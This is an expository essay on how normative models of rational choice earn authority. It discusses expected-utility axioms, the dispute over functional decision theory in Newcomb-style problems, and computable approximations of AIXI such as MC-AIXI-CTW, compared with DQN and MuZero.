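Proving that an agent meets a standard doesn't show that the standard is a good one. Philosophers often test a standard on examples. They compare a model's verdict, meaning what the model implies someone should do in a particular decision problem, with their own judgement of the case. Legg and Hutter's example of a questioner who shoots anyone accepting the thirteenth ten-dollar note is a test of this kind. It supports their view of intelligence only if readers agree that accepting the note is the intelligent choice.

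### Standards and behaviour

People who break the rules of a normative model don't refute it, just as gamblers who misjudge the odds don't refute probability theory. Baron (2012) explains in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making* that researchers use normative models as standards, to find out where people go wrong and how to help them.

Baron argues that a standard of rational choice has to be justified independently of how people behave. If researchers assumed that people are rational and derived the standard from their choices, they would conclude that nobody needs help making decisions. For the same reason, researchers can't use language models' answers to decision problems to determine which answers are right.

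Being hard to follow doesn't refute a normative model. Baron distinguishes such a model from a prescriptive one, which is a design for improving decisions, such as making a diversified portfolio the default retirement plan. Calculating expected utility takes time, and the lost time can outweigh the benefit of a better choice. A rule of thumb may then be the best method to use, but expected utility is still the standard for judging the rule. AIXI's supporters can answer the same way when critics object that nobody could follow AIXI, but this answer doesn't show that AIXI is the right standard.

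Philosophical and mathematical arguments can count for or against a normative model. So can considered judgements, which are judgements that people still hold after careful thought.

### The axioms of expected utility

Supporters of expected utility theory don't simply assert that people should maximise expected utility. They derive this from conditions on an agent's preferences, known as axioms. Beck and Jahn (2021), in *Normative Models and Their Success*, list four:

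- **Completeness:** For any options A and B, the agent prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and some third option C to a gamble between B and C with the same probabilities.
- **Continuity:** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

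An agent that satisfies all four chooses as if it gave every outcome a number and took the option with the highest expected number.

Beck and Jahn follow the philosopher Mark Colyvan in dividing the assumptions of normative models into two groups. Normative idealisations describe how agents ought to be, while descriptive idealisations are false statements about agents that simplify the mathematics.

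They regard only transitivity as a clear normative idealisation. Suppose someone violates transitivity by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each swap to something they prefer. Starting with C, this person pays to swap it for B, then B for A, then A for C, and so ends up with C again after losing three dollars.

Completeness is usually a descriptive idealisation. Someone may be unable to rank a life as a musician against a life as a doctor, and it would be odd to insist that they should. Continuity is also a descriptive idealisation. Suppose a patient prefers ten more years of life to five, and five to immediate death. Continuity requires an exact probability, say 0.7, at which the patient is indifferent between five years for certain and a gamble that gives ten years with that probability and immediate death otherwise. At 0.7001, the patient would prefer the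 gamble. Hardly anyone has such precise preferences, and nobody has a duty to acquire them.

Economists and philosophers have argued about independence since the 1940s. The best-known case against it is the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Together these preferences violate independence, because the two choices differ only in a part that both options share, which is an 89% chance of $1 million in the first choice and an 89% chance of nothing in the second.

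The choices alone don't refute independence, because people make mistakes. The choices count as a considered judgement against the axiom only if people still stand by both once they understand the conflict.

### Where a model gets its authority

Expected utility theory contains assumptions that are false of real people and that people have no duty to make true. Beck and Jahn ask how a model with such assumptions can give anyone a reason to act.

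A model might get its authority from its assumptions, as an argument does from its premises. For example, if you ought to live healthily, and nobody can live healthily without regular exercise, then you ought to exercise regularly. This conclusion is justified only if there is a good reason for the first premise and the second is true. Similarly, if people ought to have transitive preferences and the other axioms are true of them, they ought to follow the theory's verdicts.

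Beck and Jahn object that the other axioms are not true of people, and that modellers adopt them for convenience. Whether the axioms are still close enough to the truth depends on the model's purpose, which here is to give correct guidance. To check that continuity is close enough, you would have to know already which verdicts are correct, and then you would hardly need the model. Replacing continuity with a more realistic assumption and comparing the results doesn't avoid the problem, because some verdicts will change and you would have to know which changes matter.

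Beck and Jahn prefer an account based on patterns. People have already justified many verdicts in other ways, such as careful reflection. A model summarises these verdicts with a few assumptions, and people can extend the resulting pattern to cases where they are unsure. False assumptions are acceptable if they help capture the pattern.

Suppose the patient decides, after much thought, that five years for certain are about as good as a 70% chance of ten years and a 30% chance of immediate death. If ten years have a value of 1 and death has a value of 0, five years have a value of about 0.7. The patient must then choose between an 80% chance of five years and a 60% chance of ten, with immediate death otherwise, and has no firm opinion. The expected values are 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.60. If the model has matched the patient's firm judgements in many other cases, the patient has some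 reason to take the 60% chance of ten years. This reason depends on the estimate of 0.7, because the model favours the 80% chance of five years if five years are worth more than 0.75.

Beck and Jahn accept that, on this account, a model gives only weak guidance. Someone with no justified verdicts gets no guidance, so a model can't replace other ways of reasoning about what to do. They also leave open how many verdicts a model has to match before it deserves trust, and what to do when two models match the same verdicts but give different ones on a new case.

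AIXI has this last problem. People can judge its choices in small examples such as the game with Red and Green, but many other learning agents would choose the same buttons, so agreeing with AIXI's choices there is no reason to prefer it to those agents.

### Models with a limited scope

Formal epistemology is the mathematical study of rational belief. In *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, Roussos (2021) argues that formal epistemologists should see themselves as building models, as scientists do, rather than universal theories. He uses "theory" to mean a set of general statements that readers should take literally and that a single counterexample can refute.

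Bayesian epistemology does badly by that standard. Read literally, it requires everyone to be certain of every mathematical truth, which implies that mathematicians were irrational to doubt Fermat's Last Theorem before it was proved. Roussos thinks this is plainly wrong, and that Bayesians can avoid the implication by presenting their work as a model of uncertainty about the world, with certainty about mathematics as a simplification.

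Roussos concludes that a counterexample counts directly against a normative model only if it falls within the model's scope. Similarly, physicists treat water as a continuous fluid to study waves and as a collection of particles to study how ink spreads, and neither model is wrong just because it fails at the other's task. Roussos wants modellers to state the scope in advance, so that they can't dismiss any embarrassing example as out of scope. He also wants them to provide a "key" that explains which features of the model are advice and which are side effects of its simplifications.

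Roussos has three objections to Beck and Jahn's account. First, Beck and Jahn don't explain why a pattern in familiar cases should continue in new ones, whereas scientists can often point to a stable mechanism that produced the pattern. Second, they don't say how to identify the cases in which a model is reliable. Third, their account doesn't explain why a verdict is right, so a machine-learning program that had merely learned to reproduce people's judgements could be a successful normative model by their standard.

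One of his own tests is to remove a simplification and check whether the conclusion still holds. He warns that this is often difficult or impossible, but logical induction, by Garrabrant and colleagues, is a good example of doing it. It drops the assumption that a reasoner knows all of mathematics, and the reasoner's final prices still satisfy the laws of probability.

A conclusion that depends on one exact idealisation is poor evidence about what real agents should do. For example, simulations suggested that majority votes become more likely to go in circles as the population grows, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The simulations assumed that every possible ranking of the options was equally common among voters. Christian List proved that with suitable systematic departures from this assumption, however slight, the probability of a circle approaches zero as the population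 grows.

### Newcomb's problem

Supporters of functional decision theory rely heavily on example decisions. The most important is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box A containing $1,000 and an opaque box B. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted one-boxing, or left it empty if she predicted two-boxing.

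Treating the choice as evidence about the prediction gives these expected values:

- **One-boxing:** 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- **Two-boxing:** 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theorists answer that the predictor has already left and the agent's choice can't change what is in box B. If p is the probability that box B is full, one-boxing has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing has an expected value of p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever p is. Philosophers say it dominates one-boxing, because it gives a better result whether the box is full or empty.

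Yudkowsky and Soares compare three theories, each of which chooses the action a with the highest expected value V:

- **Evidential decision theory** uses $E(V \mid \text{Act} = a)$, the value the agent would expect on learning that it had taken the action.
- **Causal decision theory** uses $E(V \mid do(\text{Act} = a))$. The symbol "do" means setting the action to a and changing only what the action causes.
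- **Functional decision theory** uses $E(V \mid do(\text{FDT}(P,G) = a))$. Here the agent sets the output of its own decision function and changes everything that depends on that output.

P stands for the agent's beliefs, and G is a graph whose arrows show what depends on what. In the causal theorist's graph, no arrow leads from the action to box B. In Yudkowsky and Soares's graph, arrows lead from the decision function to both the action and the prediction, because the predictor reasoned about the same function. Setting the output to "one-box" therefore makes box B 99% likely to be full, and the agent compares an expected $990,000 from one-boxing with $11,000 from two-boxing.

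Functional decision theory and evidential decision theory give different answers to the smoking lesion problem. In this imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An agent who would enjoy smoking must decide whether to smoke. An evidential theorist refrains because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. A functional theorist smokes because the lesion doesn't depend on the output of anyone's decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares present smoking in this problem and one-boxing in Newcomb's problem as the right answers, and their theory gives both.

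### Who does better?

Yudkowsky and Soares judge decision theories mainly by how much utility their followers get. Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes shows why this doesn't settle the argument. In this version, the predictor puts $1 million in box B if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 in the other box. Functional decision theory requires the agent to leave the $1,000, even with the million in plain view. Causal and evidential decision theorists take both boxes.

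Suppose 1,000 followers of each of two theories play this game, the predictor is right about 99% of each group, and anyone who finds box B empty takes the $1,000.

| Theory | Box B full | Box B empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 990 people get $1,000,000 each | 10 people get $1,000 each | $990,010 |
| Causal | 10 people get $1,001,000 each | 990 people get $1,000 each | $11,000 |

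Functional theorists are far richer on average, but among people looking at a full box, causal theorists get $1,000 more. Both sides can cite the same table because functional theorists evaluate a way of deciding, while causal theorists evaluate an act in a given situation.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, which rejected it, and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He accepts that selfish followers of functional decision theory might do better over a lifetime, but denies that this makes their choices right. In his example, someone can avoid ruin by paying $1 to a blackmailer who is very good at predicting who will pay. Functional decision theory implies that the victim should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since this victim is already being blackmailed.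 He also admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

The traditional defence of two-boxing is that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that someone can invent a problem to reward any theory, even "choose the action that comes first in the alphabet". They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how the agent decides. Schwarz replies that causal theorists can call the problem unfair by their own standard, because the result also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control. He knows of no independent definition of a fair problem on which functional decision theory always does best.

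Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a causal theorist who expected to meet the predictor would gladly sign a binding promise to one-box before the predictor made her prediction. They find it strange that a correct theory would give its followers reason to stop using it. Some causal theorists accept this consequence, because signing the promise affects the prediction and one-boxing afterwards doesn't.

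Schwarz suggests changing what agents care about as another way to get the benefits of cooperation. Suppose two identical prisoners each get one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets ten years. A causal theorist who cares only about her own sentence confesses. If she cares equally about both sentences, silence is never worse, because it reduces the total from ten years to two if the other prisoner is silent, and the total is ten either way if the other confesses. Caring about others doesn't make a causal theorist one-box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz replies that this problem practically never arises in a world like ours.

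### Counterexamples to functional decision theory

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) gives the best-known counterexample, Bomb. An agent must take one of two boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left costs nothing, but if it contains a bomb, the agent burns slowly to death. A predictor, long dead, put a bomb in Left if she predicted that the agent would take Right. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another prediction.

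According to MacAskill, functional decision theory implies that the agent should take Left. An agent disposed to take Left almost always finds no bomb and saves $100. It burns with a probability of only $10^{-24}$, an expected cost of a trillionth of a dollar even if it values its life at a trillion dollars. MacAskill objects that this agent knows the bomb is there. He proposes the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who knows exactly what each action will bring should take the one with the best result.

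This principle also conflicts with some intuitions. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver will rescue someone dying in the desert only if she predicts that they will pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. After the rescue, the passenger knows exactly what paying and not paying will bring, so Guaranteed Payoffs implies that a selfish passenger shouldn't pay. Yudkowsky and Soares report that many people consider paying rational, but point out that most people would take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which has the same structure. They conclude that intuitions which change with the framing deserve little trust, but that conclusion also weakens any support that intuitions give their own theory.

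Defending functional decision theory against such examples, a commenter on Schwarz's post argued that no follower of the theory faces the losing situation if the predictor never errs, and that losses are rare if the predictor seldom errs. Schwarz replied that he had meant fallible predictors and didn't think average success across a population was the right test. Another reader quoted a defender who argued that a blackmail victim who refuses to pay may be only a hypothetical person in the blackmailer's reasoning. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that no choice of his could make him hypothetical.

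The argument from averages doesn't cover all of Schwarz's examples. In one, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. The theory therefore implies that he should have children, and he ends up worse off than someone in his position who follows causal decision theory. The reader who had defended the theory replied that if every ancestor reasoned this way, the story has no consistent beginning. Schwarz assumes only that the father probably reasoned this way, and he sees no statistical sense in which people who follow functional decision theory do better here.

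These disputes expose a limit of Beck and Jahn's account. The three decision theories agree whenever the agent's action is linked only to things it causes, which includes most ordinary decisions, such as taking a $100 note rather than a $1 note. So the verdicts that both sides accept can't show which pattern to extend, and the cases that could show it are the ones they disagree about. Restricting the theory's scope, as Roussos recommends, would exclude Bomb only if the theory's supporters also stopped claiming that it is a general account of rational choice.

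### If the function had a different output

Even if everyone agreed about the examples, functional decision theory would still be open to the objection that it relies on counterfactuals, statements about what would be the case if something were different, that start from a mathematical falsehood. To evaluate two-boxing, someone using the theory has to imagine that her decision function outputs "two-box". If the function actually outputs "one-box", this is mathematically impossible, like 6,288 + 1,048 adding up to something other than 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares give no general definition of these counterfactuals, and they call working out the dependencies involved perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

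Schwarz explains why ordinary mathematics doesn't help. Mathematicians often suppose something false and derive a contradiction from it, but any statement follows from a contradiction. By that reasoning, if the function's output were "two-box", box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

Schwarz adds that the agent's probabilities would violate the laws of probability, because the agent stays certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the output is "one-box", while supposing with certainty that the output is "two-box". Yudkowsky and Soares claim support from a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives expected utility from axioms about preferences and beliefs. But Schwarz points out that the theorem requires probabilities that obey the laws of probability.

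It is also unclear how much else should change when we suppose that the function gives a different output in one problem. For example, if it gave "two-box" in Newcomb's problem, it might no longer give "pay the driver" in the hitchhiker problem. Schwarz warns that unless the theory holds the other outputs fixed, it may recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

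MacAskill asks when a prediction depends on the agent's decision function. Suppose Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, and the predictor knows only where the agent comes from. She isn't running anything like the agent's algorithm, so a functional theorist should apparently treat the link as only a correlation and take both boxes. Yet the expected payoffs could still be $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. With these prizes, treating the choice as evidence favours one-boxing whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, so even a crude method of prediction could be accurate enough. Abram Demski, a defender of related ideas, suggested to MacAskill that the theory's supporters could accept two-boxing in such cases. MacAskill thinks this would remove much of the motivation for the theory, because the appeal of one-boxing never depended on how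 the predictor works.

He also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one does not. If the sign means "negative" in both countries, the calculators compute different things, but if it means "positive" abroad, they compute the same thing in different notation. Nothing inside the foreign calculator determines which description is right, and the same doubt applies to a predictor's simulation of an agent.

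Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible. People can also tell when someone is predicting them and can think about how the prediction would change. An agent needs only this limited ability, not a general account of impossible suppositions. But a mathematician doesn't know whether the conjecture is true, whereas the agent in Yudkowsky and Soares's example is almost certain that she will one-box and still has to evaluate two-boxing.

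They also considered an easier question, "What if I used a different decision function?" This supposition is possible, since other functions exist. But a predictor who studied the agent's actual function would not have responded to the replacement. To get the intended verdict, the agent would have to imagine that the predictor also treated the old function as if it behaved like the new one, which brings back the impossible supposition.

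Later writing has not ended the dispute. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) presented functional decision theory in a peer-reviewed philosophy journal, with new counterexamples to both its rivals. Their version also relies on dependence between separate systems that implement the same function, and they acknowledge in a draft of the paper that the theory has new conceptual problems.

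*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, returns to the problem. A predictor's program will rarely be an exact copy of the agent's, so someone has to decide whether a merely similar program would have changed its output too. If they decide by asking what the agent would expect the other program to do after learning the agent's output, they are treating that output as evidence, as evidential decision theory does. An agent who reasons this way about the smoking lesion will refuse to smoke.

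### Framework or theory?

In textbook problems, once someone supplies the beliefs P and the graph G, Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for functional decision theory determines the best action as exactly as the causal formula does. For these problems, it is too harsh to call the theory a "promissory note", as MacAskill does, or to conclude that it isn't a theory at all, as Bentham's Bulldog does.

When the predictor's program resembles the agent's but isn't a copy, the theory's recommendation depends on whether the graph has an arrow from the agent's decision function to the prediction. With the arrow, the formula gives $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so the agent one-boxes. Without it, the formula gives p × $1,000,000 for one-boxing and p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent two-boxes. If an author draws the arrow and then reports that the theory recommends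 one-boxing, the verdict tests readers' intuitions about that kind of dependence, not whether the theory can be used to identify it.

Functional decision theory is still a framework, because its user has to supply the graph. Causal decision theory also needs a graph, so by this strict test it is a framework too, but there are established methods for constructing that graph. Yudkowsky and Soares credit the computer scientist Judea Pearl with a compelling account of how to infer causes from observation and experiment. An experimenter can vary an action and see what else changes, but nobody can vary the output of a fixed mathematical function.

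AIXI's definition leaves even less unspecified, little more than the reference machine and the lifetime. To become a model, functional decision theory would need a rule that determines, from a description of two physical systems, whether the behaviour of one depends on the decision function of the other. Without such a rule, two followers of the theory who agree on every fact about the predictor's methods could draw different graphs and make opposite choices, and neither would have grounds in the theory to call the other mistaken.

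## Programs built from the models

No program can compute AIXI exactly, so any program based on it must replace some of its parts and may not share its properties. What the program's results show about AIXI depends on which parts its designers replaced and which theorems still hold. The same is true of programs derived from the Gödel machine.

### A cut-down AIXI in repeated games

One approach is to shrink the problem until a computer can search every possibility. Poland and Hutter (2005) did this in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games* for two-player games in which each player repeatedly chooses between two actions. They kept AIXI's general plan of learning with Bayes' rule and taking the action with the highest expected future reward.

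The program replaces the set of all computable environments with a set of simple opponents, whose next move depends on what both players did in the last round, possibly with some randomness. The prior is uniform over these opponents, which gives a simple prediction rule. If a pair of moves has occurred n times and the opponent cooperated in the following round c times, the program estimates the probability of cooperation as (c + 1)/(n + 2). After four cooperations out of five, this is 5/7, or about 71%.

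The program also usually planned no more than eight rounds ahead, whereas AIXI plans to the end of its lifetime. To make the program explore despite this short horizon, Poland and Hutter set it to treat 16 as a possible payoff for an untried combination of moves, although no real payoff was higher than 4.

In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The program soon learned to defect against an opponent that moved at random and to cooperate with tit-for-tat. It also learned to cooperate with an opponent that cooperates only after the program has cooperated twice in a row. This takes foresight, because defecting always scores higher in the current round.

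The program failed against an opponent that cooperates only after three cooperations in a row. Over eight rounds, cooperating with this opponent earns 0 three times and then 3 five times, a total of 15, while constant defection earns 8. The program searched deep enough to include this plan, but it assigned such an opponent a low probability. Poland and Hutter explain that it would have needed a much deeper search for the possible gain to outweigh the likely loss. A rival program called Follow or Explore, which picks among 16 simple strategies by their past results and regularly tries others at random, learned to cooperate with this opponent. It was generally much slower, and its runs lasted 20,000 rounds instead of 100.

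The program also had trouble when it played a copy of itself. Because the copies were identical, they made the same move in every round and had no data on what happened when their moves differed. Giving them different search depths removed the symmetry, but they still didn't learn to cooperate.

One theorem still partly holds after the replacements. If some policy eventually earns the best possible average reward against every opponent on a list, a Bayesian agent using that list does so too. Poland and Hutter apply a version of this theorem to their opponents, but the theorem concerns an agent that plans over the whole game, so it doesn't cover a program that looks only a few rounds ahead.

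These experiments show that a Bayesian planner with a very short list of hypotheses can learn to give up an immediate reward for a larger one later. Hutter wrote in 2012 that they confirmed AIXI's theoretical optimality "as far as limited experiments are able to do so", but "confirmed" is too strong even with that qualification. The theorems about AIXI would be true whatever the program did, and a rival did better than the program against one of the few test opponents.

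### How MC-AIXI-CTW works

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) describes a much more capable program, MC-AIXI-CTW. Hutter was one of the paper's five authors. Like AIXI, the program learns a weighted mixture of models and uses it to plan, but it has fast substitutes for AIXI's methods of doing both.

For learning, the program replaces the universal prior with context-tree weighting, a method other researchers had developed for data compression. The program writes its history as a string of bits and predicts each new bit from the most recent ones. A prediction suffix tree is a rule for doing this. One such tree has three probabilities for the next bit: one if the last bit was 1, another if the last bit was 0 and the bit before it was 1, and a third if both were 0.

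The program estimates each probability by counting. If three 1s and one 0 have followed a particular context, it estimates the probability that the next bit is 1 as (3 + ½)/(4 + 1) = 0.7.

Each tree's weight depends on the length of its description, as each environment's does in AIXI. If the program allows trees that look back three bits or more, the tree with three probabilities takes five bits to describe, so its weight is $2^{-5}$, or 1/32. A tree that ignores the history takes one bit, so its weight is 1/2.

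There are 26 trees that look back at most three bits, 458,330 that look back at most five, and far more at the 32 to 96 bits used in the tests. Context-tree weighting can still calculate the exact weighted average over all of them because different trees share most of their parts. It stores one large tree and, at each branching point, gives half the weight to stopping there and half to looking one bit further back. A new bit changes only the points along a single path, so the work for each bit grows in proportion to the number of bits the program looks back, not the number of trees.

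Gaining this speed means giving up generality. AIXI's list includes an environment that gives a reward in every prime-numbered cycle, because a short computer program can produce it, but no tree that looks back a fixed number of bits can represent that environment.

For planning, Veness and colleagues replace AIXI's exhaustive search with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures at random. Before each action, the program repeats these steps:

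1. Starting from the present, it tries out a series of actions in simulation. It favours actions that have done well in earlier simulations but also tries neglected ones.
2. After each action, it draws an observation and a reward at random from its learned model.
3. When it reaches a situation that no earlier simulation has explored, it continues with random actions up to a fixed horizon.
4. It adds up the simulated rewards and updates its estimate for every action along the way.

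The program then takes the action with the highest estimate. A small maze with two actions and two possible rewards has more than a million possible futures ten cycles long, but the program played well there with only 250 simulations per action.

### Which theorems survive

Veness and colleagues prove that the program's predictions become accurate if the environment depends only on a fixed number of recent cycles and its rules never change. The total squared error grows only with the logarithm of the number of cycles, so the average error goes to 0. The program's estimate of how well any fixed policy would do also becomes accurate. With unlimited simulations, the random search converges on the result of an exhaustive search to the same horizon.

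The most important question is whether the agent eventually acts well. Veness and colleagues prove that a Bayesian agent can come as close as desired to the best possible average reward if its lifetime is long enough and the environment always allows it to recover from mistakes. But the proof requires models that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the program has too many for that because their probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1. They argue that a finely spaced grid of probabilities would behave much the same, but admit that this argument "isn't completely rigorous".

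The program they tested also differs from the agent in that proof. It had a short, fixed planning horizon and took many actions at random during training. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration, but a program with a short horizon does, because its planning leaves out any benefit of learning that comes after the horizon.

These theorems concern a Bayesian agent with a far smaller class of environments than AIXI's, so none of them shows that the program's choices are close to AIXI's.

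### The test results

Veness and colleagues tested MC-AIXI-CTW on nine small problems. The agent received only observations and rewards, not the rules. In Tiger, a tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. The reward is 10 for opening the door with the gold, −100 for opening the door with the tiger, and −1 for listening, which indicates the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. In the 4 × 4 grid, the agent has to find a corner square without seeing where it is. Kuhn poker is a two-player game with a deck of three cards.

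After training, the researchers switched off random exploration and measured the average reward per cycle over 5,000 cycles. They also replaced the tree search with a simpler planner, which compares the possible next actions by completely random simulations and builds no tree. For five of the problems, the best possible average is known or follows from the rules:

| Problem | Training cycles | MC-AIXI-CTW | With simpler planner | Best possible |
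|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 | about 1.08 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.056 |

The opponent in rock-paper-scissors moves at random, except that it always repeats rock after winning with rock. The best plan is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper, which is certain to win. Scissors scores 0 on average against random moves, and one round in four is a certain win, so the best possible average is 0.25, which the program reached. In Tiger, the best plan is to listen until the reports for one door outnumber those for the other by two. The program's slightly higher score was luck, since opening a single wrong door carries a penalty of 100.

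The program also scored 1.28 in a maze with cheese, 0.60 at tic-tac-toe against an opponent that moved at random, and 3.97 in a longer version of Tiger. It did at least as well as two earlier learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on all eight problems, although Active-LZ was too slow to run on tic-tac-toe. Veness and colleagues wrote their own version of U-Tree because no public one existed, and they tuned its settings separately for each problem to make the comparison fair.

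The ninth problem was a version of the arcade game Pacman in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings. The game has about $10^{60}$ possible states, and nobody knows the best possible score. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when it could have caught them. Each cycle took 26 bits and the agent looked back 96 bits, so its predictions depended on fewer than four cycles of play.

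The simpler planner did almost as well on most problems. It failed badly only in the longer version of Tiger, where it scored −0.97 instead of 3.97, because the agent has to listen while sitting and then stand up before it can open a door. Veness and colleagues conclude that, in most of their tests, learning an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

### Did the program silence the critics?

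In 2012, Hutter described MC-AIXI-CTW as "finally muting earlier critique that UAI [universal artificial intelligence] is only a theory". The critics might have meant that nobody could build anything useful from AIXI, and the program answers that objection well. Its designers started from AIXI's equation, replaced the two parts that no computer could run, and got an agent that learned several games from experience alone. AIXI*tl*, the earlier computable version, was far too slow to do this.

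If the critics meant that no evidence from machines supports the claim that AIXI is the ideal agent, the program is a much weaker answer. AIXI is supposed to do well in every computable environment, but the tests covered nine problems, eight of them tiny. Hutter also writes that "AIXI" learned to play tic-tac-toe, Pacman and Kuhn poker, although the agent that played them was MC-AIXI-CTW. He adds that the same agent adapted to all these games without any knowledge of them. The agent wasn't given the rules, but Veness and colleagues chose different settings for each problem. The planning horizon ranged from 2 to 12 cycles, and choosing it well requires knowing something about the game.

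Veness and colleagues make the more modest claim that AIXI is a principle that can guide the design of algorithms, as the minimax principle guides the design of game-playing programs. Minimax chooses the move whose worst outcome is best, and a chess program that can't search the whole game still uses it on the part it can search. One useful program is enough to show that AIXI can guide design, but not that it does so better than other principles.

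### Hundreds of arcade games

Hutter also suggested a harder test, in which a single algorithm would learn Pacman and hundreds of other 1980s arcade games by trial and error. He thought this would be "sensational" and considered it feasible for a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW.

In 2013, researchers at DeepMind introduced the deep Q-network, which wasn't a variant of MC-AIXI-CTW, and tested it on seven Atari games. *Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) extended the tests to 49 games. The program used the same design and settings for every game but learned each game from scratch. On 29 of the games, it scored more than 75% as well as a professional games tester.

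The deep Q-network uses a neural network that takes in the last four screen images, each reduced to 84 by 84 pixels, and estimates the future reward for each joystick action. The program has no model of the game and no planner. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes acts at random. It stores its experiences and keeps training on random samples of them, moving each estimate closer to the reward that followed plus the estimated value of the next situation. This update comes from Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, more than ten years before AIXI.

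Veness and colleagues had already written that it would be unrealistic to expect their program to cope with real images or sound, because prediction suffix trees would need a prohibitive amount of experience. Their Pacman agent received 16 bits of observation per cycle, while the deep Q-network received 28,224 pixel values. AIXI's definition didn't help in finding a better way to handle images, because it covers every program that could produce them and so doesn't need to specify which kinds a limited learner should try first.

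The deep Q-network is therefore evidence against the idea that AIXI was the best available guide for builders in 2012, but not against AIXI as an ideal. A program can behave well using a method that looks nothing like the definition of good behaviour, just as people catch balls without solving equations of motion. The network also scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must complete a long series of actions before getting any points. Random exploration almost never finds such a series, and AIXI's definition at least specifies what a better explorer would take into account.

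MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues described in 2020, complicates the comparison. Like MC-AIXI-CTW, it learns a model and plans with Monte Carlo tree search, and it beat earlier programs on the Atari games overall. But its designers took this approach from programs that play Go and chess, so its success can't easily be credited to AIXI either.

AIXI may have influenced AI more through the people who worked on it than through its equations. Joel Veness and David Silver, who co-wrote the MC-AIXI-CTW paper, also co-wrote the 2015 paper on the deep Q-network, as did Shane Legg, Hutter's co-author on the measure of intelligence. People who knew AIXI well went on to build successful agents, but this doesn't show that they needed AIXI to do it.

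### Agents from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on AIXI has moved closer to the methods that succeeded in practice. Kim and Lee note that most practical reinforcement learning uses no model of the environment, while all the established optimal agents in AIXI's family had relied on one. Several researchers had listed finding an optimal agent without such a model as an open problem. Kim and Lee's solution is AIQI, which predicts rewards directly.

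The agent learns from past returns, meaning the total rewards that followed its earlier actions, but it has to wait for those rewards to arrive. Suppose each return covers five cycles. At the start of cycle 100, the agent knows the return for its action in cycle 95, because the rewards from cycles 95 to 99 have arrived, but it doesn't yet know the return for cycle 96. AIQI therefore predicts the return for cycle 100 from a history that includes returns only at regular intervals, such as cycles 95, 90 and 85. Separate predictors, each with its own schedule, cover the cycles in between.

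Kim and Lee also ran experiments with a computable approximation of AIQI, but their case for the agent rests on the theorems. The theorems apply to a program only if it meets their grain-of-truth condition, which a short list of predictors may not meet even in a simple environment.

Self-AIXI takes a similar approach. It estimates the value of each choice by predicting its own later actions, whereas AIXI searches through possible later actions. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes it as a way to approximate AIXI's policy without exhaustive search. Wyeth and colleagues compare it to practical systems that run a computationally intensive search and then train a model to imitate the results. They describe Self-AIXI as an extreme case that does no search.

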